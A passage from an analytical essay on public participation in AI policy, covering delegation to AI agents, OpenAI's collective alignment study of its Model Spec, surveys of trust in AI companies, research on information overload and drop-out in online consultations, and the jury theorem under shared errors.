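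Organisers could prompt users to supervise their agents instead of relying on them to do it on their own initiative. They could require each user to answer a few questions on a topic before the agent's opinion on it counts. This would probably make the opinions more varied, but it would use up some of the time that delegation saves. Organisers could also ask randomly chosen users to answer a question before they see their agent's answer. With 1,000 replies, they could estimate the rate of agreement between agents and users to within about 3 percentage points, and check whether agents do worse for people with unusual views. They could also suspend agents whose users never reply.

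## The objection that people disengage because their input changes little

Only 8 of 91 Habermolt users had revised an opinion their agent submitted. Perhaps the rest were too busy, but they may also have seen little reason to check, since correcting an agent matters only if somebody with power acts on the result. Some critics would say the same about public input on AI in general. The sponsor sets the questions, interprets the answers and makes the final decision, so people who stay away or answer carelessly may be acting sensibly. If that is right, overload isn't why people disengage, and AI mediators and shorter reading lists won't bring them back.

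### Why the sponsor's commitment matters

A participant's influence depends both on the size of the crowd and on what the sponsor does with the result. In a simple model,

influence = *s* × *t*,

where *s* is the chance that the sponsor follows the majority and *t* is the chance that one person's vote decides what the majority is. If 1,000 other people vote by tossing coins, *t* is about 2.5%. With a sponsor who follows the crowd one time in ten, each person's influence is about 0.25%. The organisers could raise it to 2.5% by getting the sponsor to commit to the result. To get the same increase without a commitment, they would have to shrink the crowd from 1,000 other voters to about ten.

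Real people don't calculate like this. Many vote in national elections, where *t* is practically zero, perhaps because they want to support their side or think voting is a duty. But those motives also depend on the result having some effect. Far fewer people would probably vote if the government had said it might ignore the result.

### Critics who put power before numbers

In DemocracyNext's *Five dimensions of scaling democratic deliberation* (2025), McKinney and Chwalisz argue that people who talk about scale usually mean the number of participants. They add four other meanings: taking deliberation to higher levels of government, holding more processes, improving the quality of each one, and giving it more effect on decisions. Processes with little effect attract charges of tokenism and "participation washing". McKinney and Chwalisz doubt that AI can do much to increase that effect, because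 getting an institution to act on recommendations takes many conversations with the people who run it.

McKinney and Chwalisz give the example of Arantzazulab, a democracy lab that opened in the Basque Country in 2020. The region had no citizens' assemblies then, and five years later it had both one-off and permanent ones. They worry that big AI-run groups will lose the trust that people build by setting their own agenda or talking over coffee between sessions. They don't oppose larger processes, though, and they accept that having more participants can help with legitimacy.

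Involve, which organises public participation, makes a similar case about Britain in *Scaling deliberative democracy has to be about more than the numbers* (2026). People there often blame deliberation's marginal place in politics on how few people take part, but Involve would rather see participation teams inside government, long partnerships with local groups, and a move from one-off events to lasting shifts in power.

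Oleart and Palomo Hernández go further, arguing that "technosolutionism", the belief that technology can fix political problems, takes the politics out of participation and bypasses the organisations that connect citizens to power (as summarised by Zaghouani (2026) in *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs*). They observed the European Commission's 2023 citizens' panel on virtual worlds, where participants received virtual-reality goggles for an online session that took place almost entirely over ordinary video calls. They thought the panel's recommendations were very friendly to business. They propose that parties, trade unions and social movements contest decisions in public. One advantage is that a union can keep pressing its demands after a randomly selected panel would have disbanded.

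They also describe the Habermas Machine as "deliberation without citizens", and Palomo Hernández (2025) writes in *Towards Automating Deliberation?* that its design "relegates humans to a secondary role". That seems a little harsh, since participants in the 2024 study ranked the statements, criticised the winner and chose the final version. But they didn't choose the questions, and no institution had to act on their answers.

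None of these critics measures drop-out. They argue mainly that public input ought to have power, which could be true even if many people willingly joined consultations that had none. Showing that people disengage because their input changes little would require separate evidence.

### OpenAI's collective alignment study

OpenAI's 2025 study is a useful case because it limited how much people had to read but left the decisions with the company. OpenAI recruited roughly 1,000 people who came originally from more than 50 countries, and about a third of them lived in the United States. They had to be able to read English but could explain their answers in their native language.

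Participants ranked four replies to each prompt. OpenAI had generated three of them to cover a realistic range of opinion, and the fourth came from GPT-4o, an older model. Participants also scored ready-made criteria for judging the replies and wrote some of their own. Someone who completed 20 prompts read 80 replies, which would take 50 minutes at 150 words each.

OpenAI then compared these preferences with its Model Spec, which the participants hadn't seen. It built a Model Spec Ranker, which used the reasoning model GPT-5 Thinking to rank the same replies according to the Spec. On average, participants agreed with the ranker about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity. Disagreements were mostly about the limits of acceptable speech, including political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

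Four replies make six pairs. If OpenAI measured agreement by pairs, participants and the ranker disagreed on a little over one pair per prompt, whereas random rankings would disagree on three. That is fairly good agreement, but some of it may reflect general human preferences rather than the Spec. OpenAI warns that the ranker's underlying model had learned from data on human preferences, which probably affected how it interpreted the Spec. OpenAI could check by running the ranker without the Spec, or with some of its principles reversed, and measuring how far agreement fell from 80%.

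### From rankings to proposals

OpenAI tried two ways of turning the disagreements into changes to the Spec. In the automated process, a reasoning model looked for patterns in the disagreements, suggested changes, and used the ranker to test which ones brought the Spec closer to participants' rankings. One version examined conversations in large batches and another examined them one at a time, but their suggestions overlapped substantially.

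In the other process, a researcher reviewed the participants' preferences as a whole and drafted the changes. A reasoning model then judged whether the participants' written reasons supported, contradicted or didn't address each change. In one conversation, the researcher inferred that participants would want the model to detect an indirect sign of suicidal intent, which the automated process had missed.

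OpenAI expects the researcher-led process to stop working well as the number of participants grows. Growth would therefore push the company towards the automated process, which participants would find harder to follow. OpenAI concedes that a process with many automated parts "may not offer enough legitimacy".

Participants never voted on the final proposals, and OpenAI acknowledges that its interpretation may not match what they meant. For example, a person who ranks a blunt reply first might want all replies to be blunter, or might just have found the other three evasive. Asking them would have taken little of each person's time. A ten-minute ballot on the proposed changes would take 1,000 people about 167 hours in total. Konya and colleagues had already put draft policies to new groups of participants in 2023.

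### What reached the Model Spec

The proposals went through OpenAI's internal review. The company distinguished clarifications, where participants wanted something the Spec already intended but expressed ambiguously, from changes of principle, where they wanted something different. OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), an AI vendor's summary of the announcement, lists three outcomes, and LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) gives the same ones:

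| Proposal | Outcome | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Clearer permission for political content aimed at a broad audience | Adopted | The existing wording was ambiguous |
| More political content tailored to particular audiences | Not adopted | Risk of targeting individuals on a large scale |
| Erotica for consenting adults | Deferred | Needs more research and product work |

The old wording allowed general persuasive political content. According to OwnYourAI, the new wording allows political content "crafted for an unspecified or broad audience" on any topic, including a specific politician, party or campaign. Both versions forbid manipulating people by exploiting the characteristics of an individual or demographic group. The change would help a user who wants a speech supporting a named candidate, because it would be less ambiguous whether the speech counts as allowed content.

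OwnYourAI calls this one of the adopted changes, so there were others. OpenAI updated the Spec on 12 September 2025, 16 days after it announced the study. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* credit the public with "several other improvements" in that update but don't list them. To find out what the study had changed, a participant would need to compare the two versions of the Spec, and even then couldn't be sure which edits came from the public.

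Of these three proposals, OpenAI adopted the one that fitted its existing principles and held back the two that would have loosened its rules. Critics can fairly say that participants helped with drafting while the company kept control of policy. But OpenAI did publish its reasons and the participants' data. CoVal, a later collection of criteria for judging AI replies, is also based on that data. Collective Constitutional AI gave public votes a more direct effect on the text, but only for an experimental model.

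OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) describes pilot studies before this study, in which around 1,000 people reviewed model behaviour and proposed rules. The notes on the first two Spec updates after the study, in October and December 2025, don't mention public input, although these updates added sections on people's real-world relationships and on users under 18. Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*, which republishes the company's announcements, has entries for Spec updates in August and October 2026, and they don't mention public input either. OpenAI may have used some public input without saying so, but participants can't respond to their influence if they never hear about it.

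OpenAI's announcement doesn't report how many participants dropped out or answered carelessly, so the study shows how little control participants had but not whether this discouraged them. Many may have been happy just to give an opinion.

### The developers' reply

Developers can reply that participants shouldn't decide everything. OpenAI's reviewers considered risks that couldn't be seen in the rankings, such as mass manipulation, and whether a model could reliably tell what a user intends. A participant who likes one persuasive letter can't tell from it what would happen if a campaign sent a million, each written for its recipient.

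The Spec's structure also limits what needs a vote. OpenAI explains in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* that a relatively small set of hard rules, mostly against contributing to serious harm or breaking the law, binds both users and developers. The other policies are defaults that people can change with instructions. OpenAI is less likely to adopt public proposals that concern rules higher in this hierarchy. That seems right for the extreme cases, since majority support shouldn't be enough to make the model provide bomb recipes. Someone who dislikes the default tone can ask for a different one without having to persuade anyone else.

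Proposals also have to be feasible. In its Model Spec, OpenAI tries to describe behaviour that its models already show or that it expects within about three months, so a proposal that needs a year of work on age checks doesn't fit, however popular it is. But OpenAI's stated goals for the Spec also include maintaining its "license to operate", and the public can reasonably ask how much of a refusal is about safety and how much is about the company's own position.

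Critics can accept nearly all of this and still object to how OpenAI used the study. OpenAI rejected tailored political content because of a danger that its questions hadn't asked participants to consider. It could have explained the danger and asked again. Participants might then have agreed with the company. If they hadn't, OpenAI would have had to explain why it was overruling people who had heard its argument. Either result would have been more useful than a preference the company could dismiss as incomplete.

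A company can also give participants more influence while keeping its veto. It could decide before the study which questions are open, promise a written answer to each popular proposal, and let participants add their own questions. Safety and law are good reasons to refuse some proposals, but they don't prevent a company from telling participants what happened to the rest.

### Trust in AI companies

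Americans don't seem inclined to leave these decisions to AI companies. For *Results from the first Anthropic Public Record*, Anthropic (2026) commissioned an online survey of 51,993 Americans aged 16 and over. YouGov carried it out in November and December 2025 and weighted the answers to match the population. Respondents said whether they trusted various institutions to make decisions about how AI is developed and used:

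| Institution | Share who trust it |
|---|---|
| Independent experts | 43% |
| Federal government | 20% |
| International bodies | 20% |
| State and local government | 19% |
| AI companies | 15% |

The national margin of error is only 0.6 percentage points, so sampling error can't explain why AI companies come last. The other 85% may not all distrust them, because some skipped the question or answered "don't know". The comparison also leaves out citizens' assemblies and other forms of public input, so it can't show whether people would trust those more.

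This evidence concerns trust and doesn't show whether people drop out. Distrust could keep people away from a company's consultation, but it could also give them a stronger reason to demand a say. Nearly 52,000 people did answer Anthropic's questions, although they were members of YouGov's panel and may not have known or cared who was asking.

In the survey, people who used AI every day at work and at home trusted every institution more, including AI companies, and were less inclined to want AI development slowed or stopped. A consultation that attracts mostly enthusiasts will therefore probably understate distrust of the company running it. Handing recruitment and analysis to independent experts might attract more sceptics, though less than half the public trusts even the experts.

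### Whether more influence would raise participation

The cases described earlier don't fit a simple version of the objection. Meta was still working out how to use public input when it held its 2023 forum, yet 1,541 of the 1,545 participants completed the final survey. Vanguard offered small investors a choice over how it cast real votes, and only 2% of those eligible took it. But Meta's participants may have expected more influence than they got, and a person with a few shares has very little influence however seriously the company takes the vote. Neither case compares people who were offered influence with similar people who weren't.

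Zaghouani cites Fishkin's work for the claim that about 70% of participants change their views when they believe their voice matters. Even if the figure is right, it describes changes of opinion, not attendance or effort. It also doesn't show what the same people would have done if they had thought nobody was listening.

A company could test the objection experimentally by adding a promise to half of its invitations, such as a commitment to adopt each of the ten most popular proposals or publish its reasons for refusing. In Meta's forum, 39% of those invited took part. The organisers would need about 1,500 invitations of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 44%. Meta sent 3,974, which would have been enough. The organisers could also compare how carefully the two groups explained their answers. After the event, they could tell a random half of the participants what had changed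 and see whether that half was more likely to return for the next one.

Telling people about their influence is harder when an AI model writes the result. Zaghouani proposes software that links each clause of a group statement to the contributions behind it. To test a link, the software removes a contribution, regenerates the clause and measures the change. A participant could then ask what their contribution had influenced. In a group of 1,000, however, removing one contribution will rarely change anything, so the answer would often be "nothing". Removing all the contributions that made a similar point would be more informative, and probably less discouraging.

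Participants in Zaghouani's scheme could also challenge a clause that misrepresents them, and people would have the final say on the statement, including a veto. Each person could make at least three challenges per round, with a higher limit for those whose views the statement under-represents. If 1,000 people made three challenges each, the organisers would have 3,000 to consider, which would take 250 hours at five minutes per challenge. A model could save time by grouping similar challenges, but participants would then have to trust that it had grouped them correctly.

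## Whether volume, disagreement and the use of AI drive people away

Organisers could test whether long reading lists drive people away by randomly assigning participants different amounts to read and counting who stays. Most of the evidence on volume is weaker than this, because it comes mainly from observing busy online groups, where the people, the topics and the amount of text all vary together. Researchers have run randomised experiments on disagreement and on the use of AI, but these mostly measure outcomes other than whether people leave.

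### Busy newsgroups keep fewer of their posters

*Information Overload and the Message Dynamics of Online Interaction Spaces* (Jones, Ravid and Rafaeli, 2004) analysed 2.65 million messages posted in 1999 and 2000 to 600 newsgroups on Usenet, an early system of public discussion boards.

They expected overload to work as follows. As a newsgroup gets busier, keeping up takes more effort. Members can try harder for a while, but eventually they have to save effort or leave. They can save effort by skipping long messages and answering short ones, or by writing shorter replies. Those who still can't keep up stop posting. Without anyone planning it, the group ends up with brief exchanges, unanswered long messages and high turnover.

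The data broadly fit this account. Replies averaged 126 words of new text in the quarter of cases where the fewest people replied in a week, compared with 107 words in the quarter where the most people did. A few very long messages can distort the average of a small group, so the researchers also ranked messages by length. Replies in busier groups were still shorter, although the ranking couldn't show by how much.

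Opening messages that started a discussion averaged 144 words of new text, and those that didn't averaged 317. Some of the long ones may have been announcements that didn't need a reply. A new message was more likely to start a discussion in a busy group than in a quiet one. So high volume seems to have reduced replies to long messages without making replies rarer overall.

Only 11.5% of newsgroup posters sent messages two months in a row. Busier newsgroups tended to have a smaller share of posters who had also posted the month before. The correlation was −0.43 across 565 groups (−1 would be a perfect inverse relationship) and −0.47 among the busiest third.

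This is a fairly strong pattern, but it could arise without anyone leaving because of overload. Suppose every newsgroup has 50 regulars who post each month. If a small group also attracts 50 passers-by, half of its posters return. If a famous group attracts 450, only 10% return, even though it has kept all its regulars. Jones and colleagues accept that their findings don't rule out other explanations. They also had no direct measure of overload, so they assumed that many newsgroups were overloaded.

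Live chat shows similar limits. *Information Overload in Group Communication* (2016) found that the average number of messages per user on Twitch, a video streaming site, peaked when a chat carried about 40 messages every five minutes, and fell when it carried more. People also asked fewer questions beyond that point. Jones, Moldovan and colleagues (2008), in *Empirical evidence of information overload constraining chat channel community interactions*, found that no more than about 40 people posted in any 20 minutes, even in channels with hundreds of users. Both studies are observational, and the Twitch data don't include viewers who weren't chatting, so people who fell silent may have kept watching. Chat also scrolls away within seconds, whereas participants in a written consultation can come back to the text the next day. The exact limits are therefore a poor guide to how many contributions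 organisers should show.

### A simulation of how overload silences people

Gunaratne, Baral and colleagues (2019), in *The Effects of Information Overload on Online Conversation Dynamics*, built a computer model in which each user has a queue of messages to consider answering. Up to a threshold, users can consider everything in the queue. Above it, they ignore the extra messages and also get through fewer of the rest. In each hour,

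new capacity = previous capacity − (excess messages)^α,

where the excess is the number of messages above the threshold, and α is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how badly the excess hurts. The oldest messages drop out of the queue first.

Suppose the threshold is 30 messages an hour and α is 0.8. A user with 30 messages waiting can consider all of them. With 40 waiting, the excess is 10, and 10^0.8 is about 6, so the user considers only 24. With 60 waiting, the excess is 30, and 30^0.8 is about 15, so the user considers 15. Doubling the messages from 30 to 60 halves the number the user considers and reduces the chance that the user considers a particular message from 100% to 25%.

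The researchers fitted the model to 1,661 Twitter accounts that discussed a cryptocurrency called Electroneum in 2018. A threshold of 30 and an α of 0.8 gave the best overall match to the real conversations. With these settings, simulated users typically considered about seven messages an hour, and those receiving more than 50 couldn't respond at all. Once a user saw a conversation more than about twice an hour, seeing it again generally made them less likely to join it.

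An earlier study of Twitter had also put the threshold at about 30 tweets an hour, but the two results aren't fully independent because Gunaratne and colleagues took the form of the overload effect from that study. A threshold of about 20 with a much milder loss also matched the number of people in each conversation well. More importantly, the researchers built overload into the model, so the simulation shows only that overload could have produced the pattern on Twitter. The simulated users also never quit for good, as participants in a consultation might. They go quiet when messages pile up and can start again when the pile shrinks.

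### Duplicate and unseen proposals on Decide Madrid

Decide Madrid, the city council's participation website, is closer to a public consultation. Residents can propose local policies and comment on or support each other's proposals. A proposal advances only if 1% of eligible voters, or about 27,000 people, support it. According to Arana-Catania and colleagues, more than 430,000 users had submitted over 26,000 proposals and cast more than 3 million votes of support, but only two proposals had reached the threshold.

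Those 3 million votes would have been enough to carry about 110 proposals if people had pooled them perfectly. Instead, each proposal got an average of about 115 votes, partly because users couldn't find each other's ideas. At least four proposals, for example, were about advertising on car windscreens. If 27,000 people wanted it banned and split evenly between four proposals, each would get 6,750 votes and all four would fail.

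*Online platforms of public participation* (Davies, 2020) describes how a long list of proposals can keep growing. Users have trouble finding proposals that interest them, so they write new ones that duplicate the old, and the next visitor has more to search through. About 65% of the people who wrote anything on the site wrote just one proposal or comment. Some may have given up, but others may have had only one thing to say.

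Low participation in Madrid may have had causes other than volume. Davies reports that 56% of residents knew about the site but fewer than 10% of the population had registered. Possible reasons include lack of time, interest or internet access, doubts about the quality of proposals, and fear that the budget was too small to change much. Activity rose when the city spent €200,000 promoting the site in 2016, but it soon fell back. Since almost every proposal failed, users also had good reason to conclude that their input changed little. The effects of overload and lack of influence are hard to separate here because overload helped cause the failures.

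Reykjavik avoids one of these problems because its city council reviews the five most popular ideas on its website every month. Some ideas therefore always get an answer, even if support is thinly spread. Participation still leans towards people with university degrees, people with higher salaries and people aged 36 to 55. Comparing two cities can't show how the monthly review affects participation, but other organisers could easily try it.

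Arana-Catania and colleagues tested software for finding similar proposals by asking 14 volunteers in a laboratory to find four proposals like a given one. This took an average of 381 seconds on the original site, 225 seconds with automatically generated tags, and 157 seconds with a list of related proposals. The volunteers also found the new tools easier to use, though they rated automatic summaries of the comments only 3.1 out of 5 for relevance. The time savings are large enough to be convincing even with 14 people. But these volunteers had agreed to finish the tasks, so we can't tell from the test whether residents at home would stay longer or come back. Better search also can't help residents who have never heard of the site. Behrendt, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning for Enhancing Deliberation in Online Political Discussions and Participatory Processes*, point out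 that a consultation is promoted before there is anything for this kind of software to work on.

### Whether opposing views put people off

A long list of contributions usually contains views the reader dislikes, and these might drive people away even if the list were short. The political scientist Diana Mutz found in 2002 that people whose political discussion partners disagreed with them more were less likely to take part in politics. Mutz suggested two reasons. People who hear good arguments on both sides may become less sure of their own position, and people with friends on both sides may avoid taking a public stand for fear of upsetting someone.

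Mutz used surveys, which can't easily show what causes what. People who care little about politics may be more willing to have friends who disagree with them. Later studies have linked disagreement to both lower and higher participation. In 2019 Jörg Matthes and colleagues combined 48 of them, with more than 70,000 people, and found that the average correlation between exposure to opposing views and participation was almost exactly zero. Some people may still withdraw while others get angry and join in, which could cancel out in the average, but the result makes a large general effect unlikely.

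Mutz's effect also seems less likely in a consultation about AI. Participants probably won't lose friends for telling a website that chatbots should refuse to write cruel jokes. Those who become unsure can say so or press "pass" on a statement, options that national election ballots rarely offer.

*Effects of Moderation and Opinion Heterogeneity on Attitude towards the Online Deliberation* (2019), a Singaporean experiment, varied disagreement directly by placing participants in one of six online discussions, which combined three levels of difference in opinion with two levels of moderation. The design suits the question, but the researchers set out to measure how people perceived the deliberation. They also assigned people to discussions after recruiting them, so the experiment can't show whether the prospect of disagreement stops people from joining.

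### Recommending comments on adhocracy+

A larger experiment tested both disagreement and a remedy for overload. Behrendt, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *Supporting Online Discussions*, recruited Germans from an online panel for a simulated citizens' assembly in July 2024. For ten days, participants discussed in small groups whether Germany should permit active euthanasia or further restrict alcohol sales. The final sample was 1,356 people with an average age of 52.

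The researchers randomly assigned participants to different versions of adhocracy+, an open-source discussion platform. In two versions, participants saw a window with someone else's comment and an invitation to reply. An AI model chose a comment from the opposing side in one version, and the software chose one at random in the other. Two further versions highlighted three "top comments", which were either the three that an AI model scored highest for quality or three chosen at random. A control group used the platform without these features.

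| Version | Average comments per person |
|---|---|
| Recommended comment, opposing view chosen by AI | 12.7 |
| Recommended comment, chosen at random | 13.0 |
| Top comments, chosen by AI | 9.4 |
| Top comments, chosen at random | 9.6 |
| Control | 9.2 |

People who received recommendations wrote about 40% more than the control group, a modest effect (about 0.3 standard deviations) because the amount people wrote varied so much. They also felt more strongly that participants responded to one another (5.6 out of 7 with the AI's recommendations, against 5.0 in the control group). Highlighting top comments made no detectable difference to how much people wrote. An earlier observational study had linked the *New York Times*'s practice of highlighting good comments to more engagement. The contrast is a reason not to rely on observation alone, although people may be more flattered when an editor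 picks their comment than when an algorithm does.

The experiment offers weak evidence that disagreement doesn't drive people away. People shown a comment that the AI had chosen as opposing their view wrote as much as those shown a random comment, and were no less satisfied. But the two groups may have seen fairly similar comments. In a separate test, the AI model identified which side a comment was on with 74% accuracy. If a discussion were evenly split and the model were equally accurate there, about three-quarters of the comments it chose would oppose the reader's view, compared with half of random comments.

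It is less clear that recommendations reduce overload. They made people write more, which gives everyone else more to read. That is welcome in a small group, but in a discussion among 1,000 people, 40% more comments would only make the list longer. The window also included a request for a reply, which may explain some of the increase. Because people in the same discussion prompt each other to write, the results are less certain than they appear in an analysis that treats each person as independent. The result is about how much participants wrote, and doesn't show that recommendations brought in more people or stopped anyone from dropping out.

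None of these experiments tested a cap on how much each person may post, or an argument map, which lists each claim once with the arguments for and against it beneath. Both would shorten the reading but could annoy people who came to have their say. Anthropic made participants vote 30 times before they could write a statement, but had no comparison group, so nobody knows how many people the rule put off.

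### The AI penalty

Some people may refuse to take part if organisers use AI to read the contributions. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in deliberation*, call this reluctance the "AI penalty". In February 2025 they surveyed 1,850 German adults, with quotas for age, gender, region and education. Each person read descriptions of six tasks in an online deliberation, such as summarising contributions or checking facts. In three of the descriptions, chosen at random, AI would do the task, and in the other three, people would do it. After each description, respondents rated how interested they would be in taking part.

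With human facilitators, 47.4% of respondents gave an answer above the midpoint of the scale, compared with 40.0% with AI. The average fell by 0.30 points on a seven-point scale, or about 0.15 standard deviations. The share who expected good deliberation fell from 56.9% to 47.5%. The use of AI therefore had a moderate negative effect, but more than half of the respondents weren't keen even with human facilitators.

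Respondents were especially hesitant about AI that summarises contributions and organises arguments, but they were about as happy to have facts checked by AI as by people. This is a problem for supporters of AI mediators, because mediators reduce overload mainly by summarising. When the 761 people who had shown no interest at least once were asked why, 45% mentioned distrust or fear of AI, and 13% said they preferred dealing with humans.

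People who saw AI as risky for society were the most reluctant. Each extra point on a seven-point scale of perceived risk added about 0.13 to the penalty. The penalty would be about 0.56 for someone two points above the average and almost zero (0.04) for someone two points below. It was also larger among people who saw fewer benefits in AI, had used it less, or were less likely to think that a machine could have a personality or a sense of humour. Attitudes to technology in general made no difference.

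This uneven turnout is a bigger problem for a consultation about AI than for most others, because the people who stay away differ from the rest in their views on the subject being discussed. If half the people invited to an AI-run discussion were worried about AI, and 30% of the worried half and 45% of the other half accepted, the worried would make up only 40% of participants. Organisers could partly correct for this by asking about attitudes to AI in the invitation survey and weighting the results by the answers.

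### Why a stated intention is not behaviour

Jungherr and Rauchfleisch measured people's stated interest in taking part, which takes much less effort to give than actual participation. In their survey, people with full-time jobs were slightly more willing to take part than others, and having young children made no difference. Time would probably have mattered more if respondents had actually had to give up an evening. The number of people who take part can be much smaller than the number who agree to. In the Singaporean experiment, the organisers invited more than 1,200 people who had already agreed to join the platform, and 510 of them, no more than about 42%, ever logged in.

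The real penalty could be smaller than the survey suggests. Each respondent saw both AI and human versions, which draws attention to the difference, whereas a real invitation would describe only one. People may also mind AI less once they have tried it. Participants in the Habermas Machine study preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators. On adhocracy+, people who received recommendations were somewhat more likely to think AI was involved, but were just as satisfied with the platform as the control group. However, these people had already joined studies, so the results don't show how those who would have declined would react.

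It could also be larger, because a respondent who is mildly put off by AI may still tick "somewhat interested" in a survey but delete a real invitation. If the survey's proportional drop of about 16% carried over to Meta's 2023 forum, attendance would fall from 39% of those invited to about 33%. Nobody has tested this with real invitations to a consultation on AI values. *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (2026) studies the question in the United States and Britain, but it too relies on people's stated willingness to participate.

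Organisers may be able to reduce the penalty by keeping people in charge of some steps. *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024) reports lessons from ten teams that OpenAI funded to try out public input on AI. Some participants were nervous about AI helping to write policy and wanted to know when and how organisers used it. One team found that the public still saw the process as trustworthy when experts edited the AI's drafts or people held a final vote. However, that evidence comes from people who took part, and the survey in Germany suggests that those who don't take part are harder to persuade.

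### What consultations on AI values report

Organisers of consultations on AI values have published little about who drops out. Nearly everyone in Meta's 2023 forum completed the final survey. Anthropic reportedly left many responses out of its published interviews, but it removed some for its own reasons, so the number missing doesn't show how many people dropped out. Some people in OpenAI's 2025 study reviewed more prompts than others, which could have shown when people lose interest, but OpenAI didn't report how many stopped early.

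None of these consultations compared drop-out between people randomly assigned short and long tasks, and none reports completion rates by language or education. The evidence that these differences matter is only indirect. Most of the teams OpenAI funded had serious difficulty recruiting people with poor access to digital technology. A team in the Philippines found that speech recognition software worked poorly for Tagalog, Binisaya and Hiligaynon, which made discussions in those languages hard to transcribe. Some teams also noticed that people recruited online were more optimistic about AI and more supportive of how models behave. A consultation could therefore report a high completion rate because it never recruited the people most likely to drop out.

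Companies could publish much of the missing information without running new studies. They already know how many people opened the first question, where each person stopped, and which language they used. A table of these numbers would show, for instance, whether Portuguese speakers leave at a badly translated question, though not whether a shorter task would have kept them.

### An experiment that would settle the matter

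An AI company could use one large consultation to test whether AI facilitation discourages people from joining. It would first draw up a list of people to invite and record their education, language and attitude to AI, so that it could also study those who never join. Half of the invitations would say that people will facilitate the discussion and half that AI will, and each group would have to get the kind of facilitation its invitation described. If 39% of people accept the invitation to a discussion facilitated by people, 1,000 invitations of each kind would give an 80% chance of detecting a drop to 33% for the AI version.

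Once people had joined, a second lottery would decide whether each of them is shown 20 or 200 contributions of 50 words each, which would take about 4 or 42 minutes to read. A third would decide whether most of the contributions agree with the participant or half of them disagree. Everyone would answer the same questions at the end. With about 2,200 participants, the company would have an 80% chance of detecting an effect if the larger volume lowered completion from 80% to 75%, and it could use the same people to test the effect of disagreement. At the acceptance rates above, it would need to send about 6,100 invitations in total.

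The company would need roughly four times as many participants, or about 8,800, to find out whether long reading lists are more likely to drive away people with less education. Anthropic interviewed far more people than that in a week.

The company should invite everyone back a month later and count who returns. It should also check that those who finish have done the reading, since a participant given 200 contributions can scroll to the end without reading them. It could ask each person to pick out, from a short list, an argument they had been shown.

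## Whether more people and more varied opinions improve judgement

People who read a long list to the end may still judge badly, though having many participants may help them judge better than a small group would. The classic argument for large numbers is the jury theorem, which the French mathematician Condorcet published in 1785.

### The jury theorem and shared errors

Suppose an odd number of people choose between two answers, one of which is correct. Each has the same chance *p* of being right, *p* is above one half, and they judge independently, so one person's mistake doesn't make anyone else's more likely. The majority is then more likely to be right than any single member, and its chance of being right approaches certainty as the group grows. For *n* people, that chance is the sum of

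C(*n*, *k*) × *p*^*k* × (1 − *p*)^(*n* − *k*)

over every possible majority, from *k* = (*n* + 1) ÷ 2 to *k* = *n*. C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to pick the *k* people who are right.

Adding people to a group makes its majority more likely to be right only if each person is right more than half the time. If each person is right 60% of the time, the majority is right 75.3% of the time in a group of 11 and 97.9% of the time in a group of 101. If each person is right only 40% of the time, the majority in a group of 101 is right 2.1% of the time.

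Independence is the harder condition to meet. *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation* (2018) explains that people's errors coincide partly because they watch the same news, browse the same websites and have the same cognitive biases. Agreement can therefore increase without any gain in accuracy.

As an illustration, suppose everyone in a consultation reads the same briefing. Four times out of five the briefing is sound, and each reader is right 70% of the time. Otherwise it is misleading, and each reader is right only 20% of the time. The average reader is still right 60% of the time, but the majority does much worse than the theorem predicts for independent judges:

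| Judges | Majority right, independent errors | Majority right, shared briefing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60% |
| 11 | 75.3% | 74.0% |
| 101 | 97.9% | 80.0% |
| 1,001 | Over 99.9% | 80.0% |

The shared briefing hardly matters for a group of 11. In a group of 101, whether the majority is right depends almost entirely on whether the briefing is sound, so adding more people does little to improve accuracy. Organisers of a large consultation who want accuracy would do better to check the briefing, and any AI-written summary that everyone reads, than to recruit another thousand people.

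### Repeated arguments count too often

Participants can also pick up shared errors by reading each other. Many overlook that several contributions come from the same source. Enríquez and colleagues listed this error, called correlation neglect, among the dangers of online deliberation.

In *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation*, Enke and Zimmermann (2013) paid people to estimate how many items were in an imaginary container. In one round, four computers made independent guesses of 12, 9, 10 and 0. Participants saw the 12 directly. Three intermediaries each averaged the 12 with one of the other guesses, and reported 10.5, 11 and 6. Participants knew how this worked, so they could double each report and subtract 12 to recover 9, 10 and 0.

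The four original guesses average 7.75. Averaging the four reports at face value gives 9.88, because the guess of 12 is part of all of them. The true number was 10, so this mistake would have helped in that round. In another round, where the true number was 4,698, the same mistake would have turned a good estimate of 4,810 into 3,209.

Enke and Zimmermann scored how far each person neglected the overlap between reports, from 0 (corrected for it fully) to 1 (ignored it). The median was 0.68 among 47 people who saw overlapping reports and 0.05 among 47 who saw the same guesses separately. Tripling the payment hardly changed the first median (0.65), but simplifying the task lowered it to 0.00. In the journal version, Enke and Zimmermann (2019) concluded that most people have the mathematical skill to avoid the error but approach the problem wrongly once it becomes moderately complex. Directing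 people's attention to the overlap greatly improved their estimates, which suggests that a consultation platform could help by labelling arguments that share a source.

But noticing repetition isn't enough. *Influence of Repetition through Limited Recall* (Sassine, Rahimian and Eckles, 2022) used "The Dress", a photograph that looks blue and black to some people and white and gold to others. The researchers recruited 1,444 American online workers and removed 416 who failed attention checks or gave wildly wrong answers. The rest read a feed of real comments from 8 or 10 people, one of whom might appear up to six times, and then estimated how many people saw each colour. They were paid more for correct counts.

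When one person's comment appeared six times, participants counted about one extra supporter on average. About 90% noticed that a feed contained repeats when the comment appeared five times, so they miscounted despite knowing about the repetition. One extra supporter among eight people is a modest error, but Sassine and colleagues consider it a lower bound for ordinary feeds, where readers aren't paid to count carefully and the repeats use different words.

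*Here's Your Evidence* (2024), which examines public Twitter discussions of COVID-19 science, describes a similar "illusion of consensus". People tend to give a claim the same weight whether it comes from one original source or several, as long as the same number of secondary sources repeat it.

Organisers of a consultation about values could show each repeated argument once, alongside the number of people who made it. If 400 people write that chatbots should never pretend to be human because users deserve to know, readers would need to read the argument only once but would still see that 400 people made it. Simply deleting the duplicates would be a mistake because it would hide how much support the argument has.

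### Small groups within a crowd

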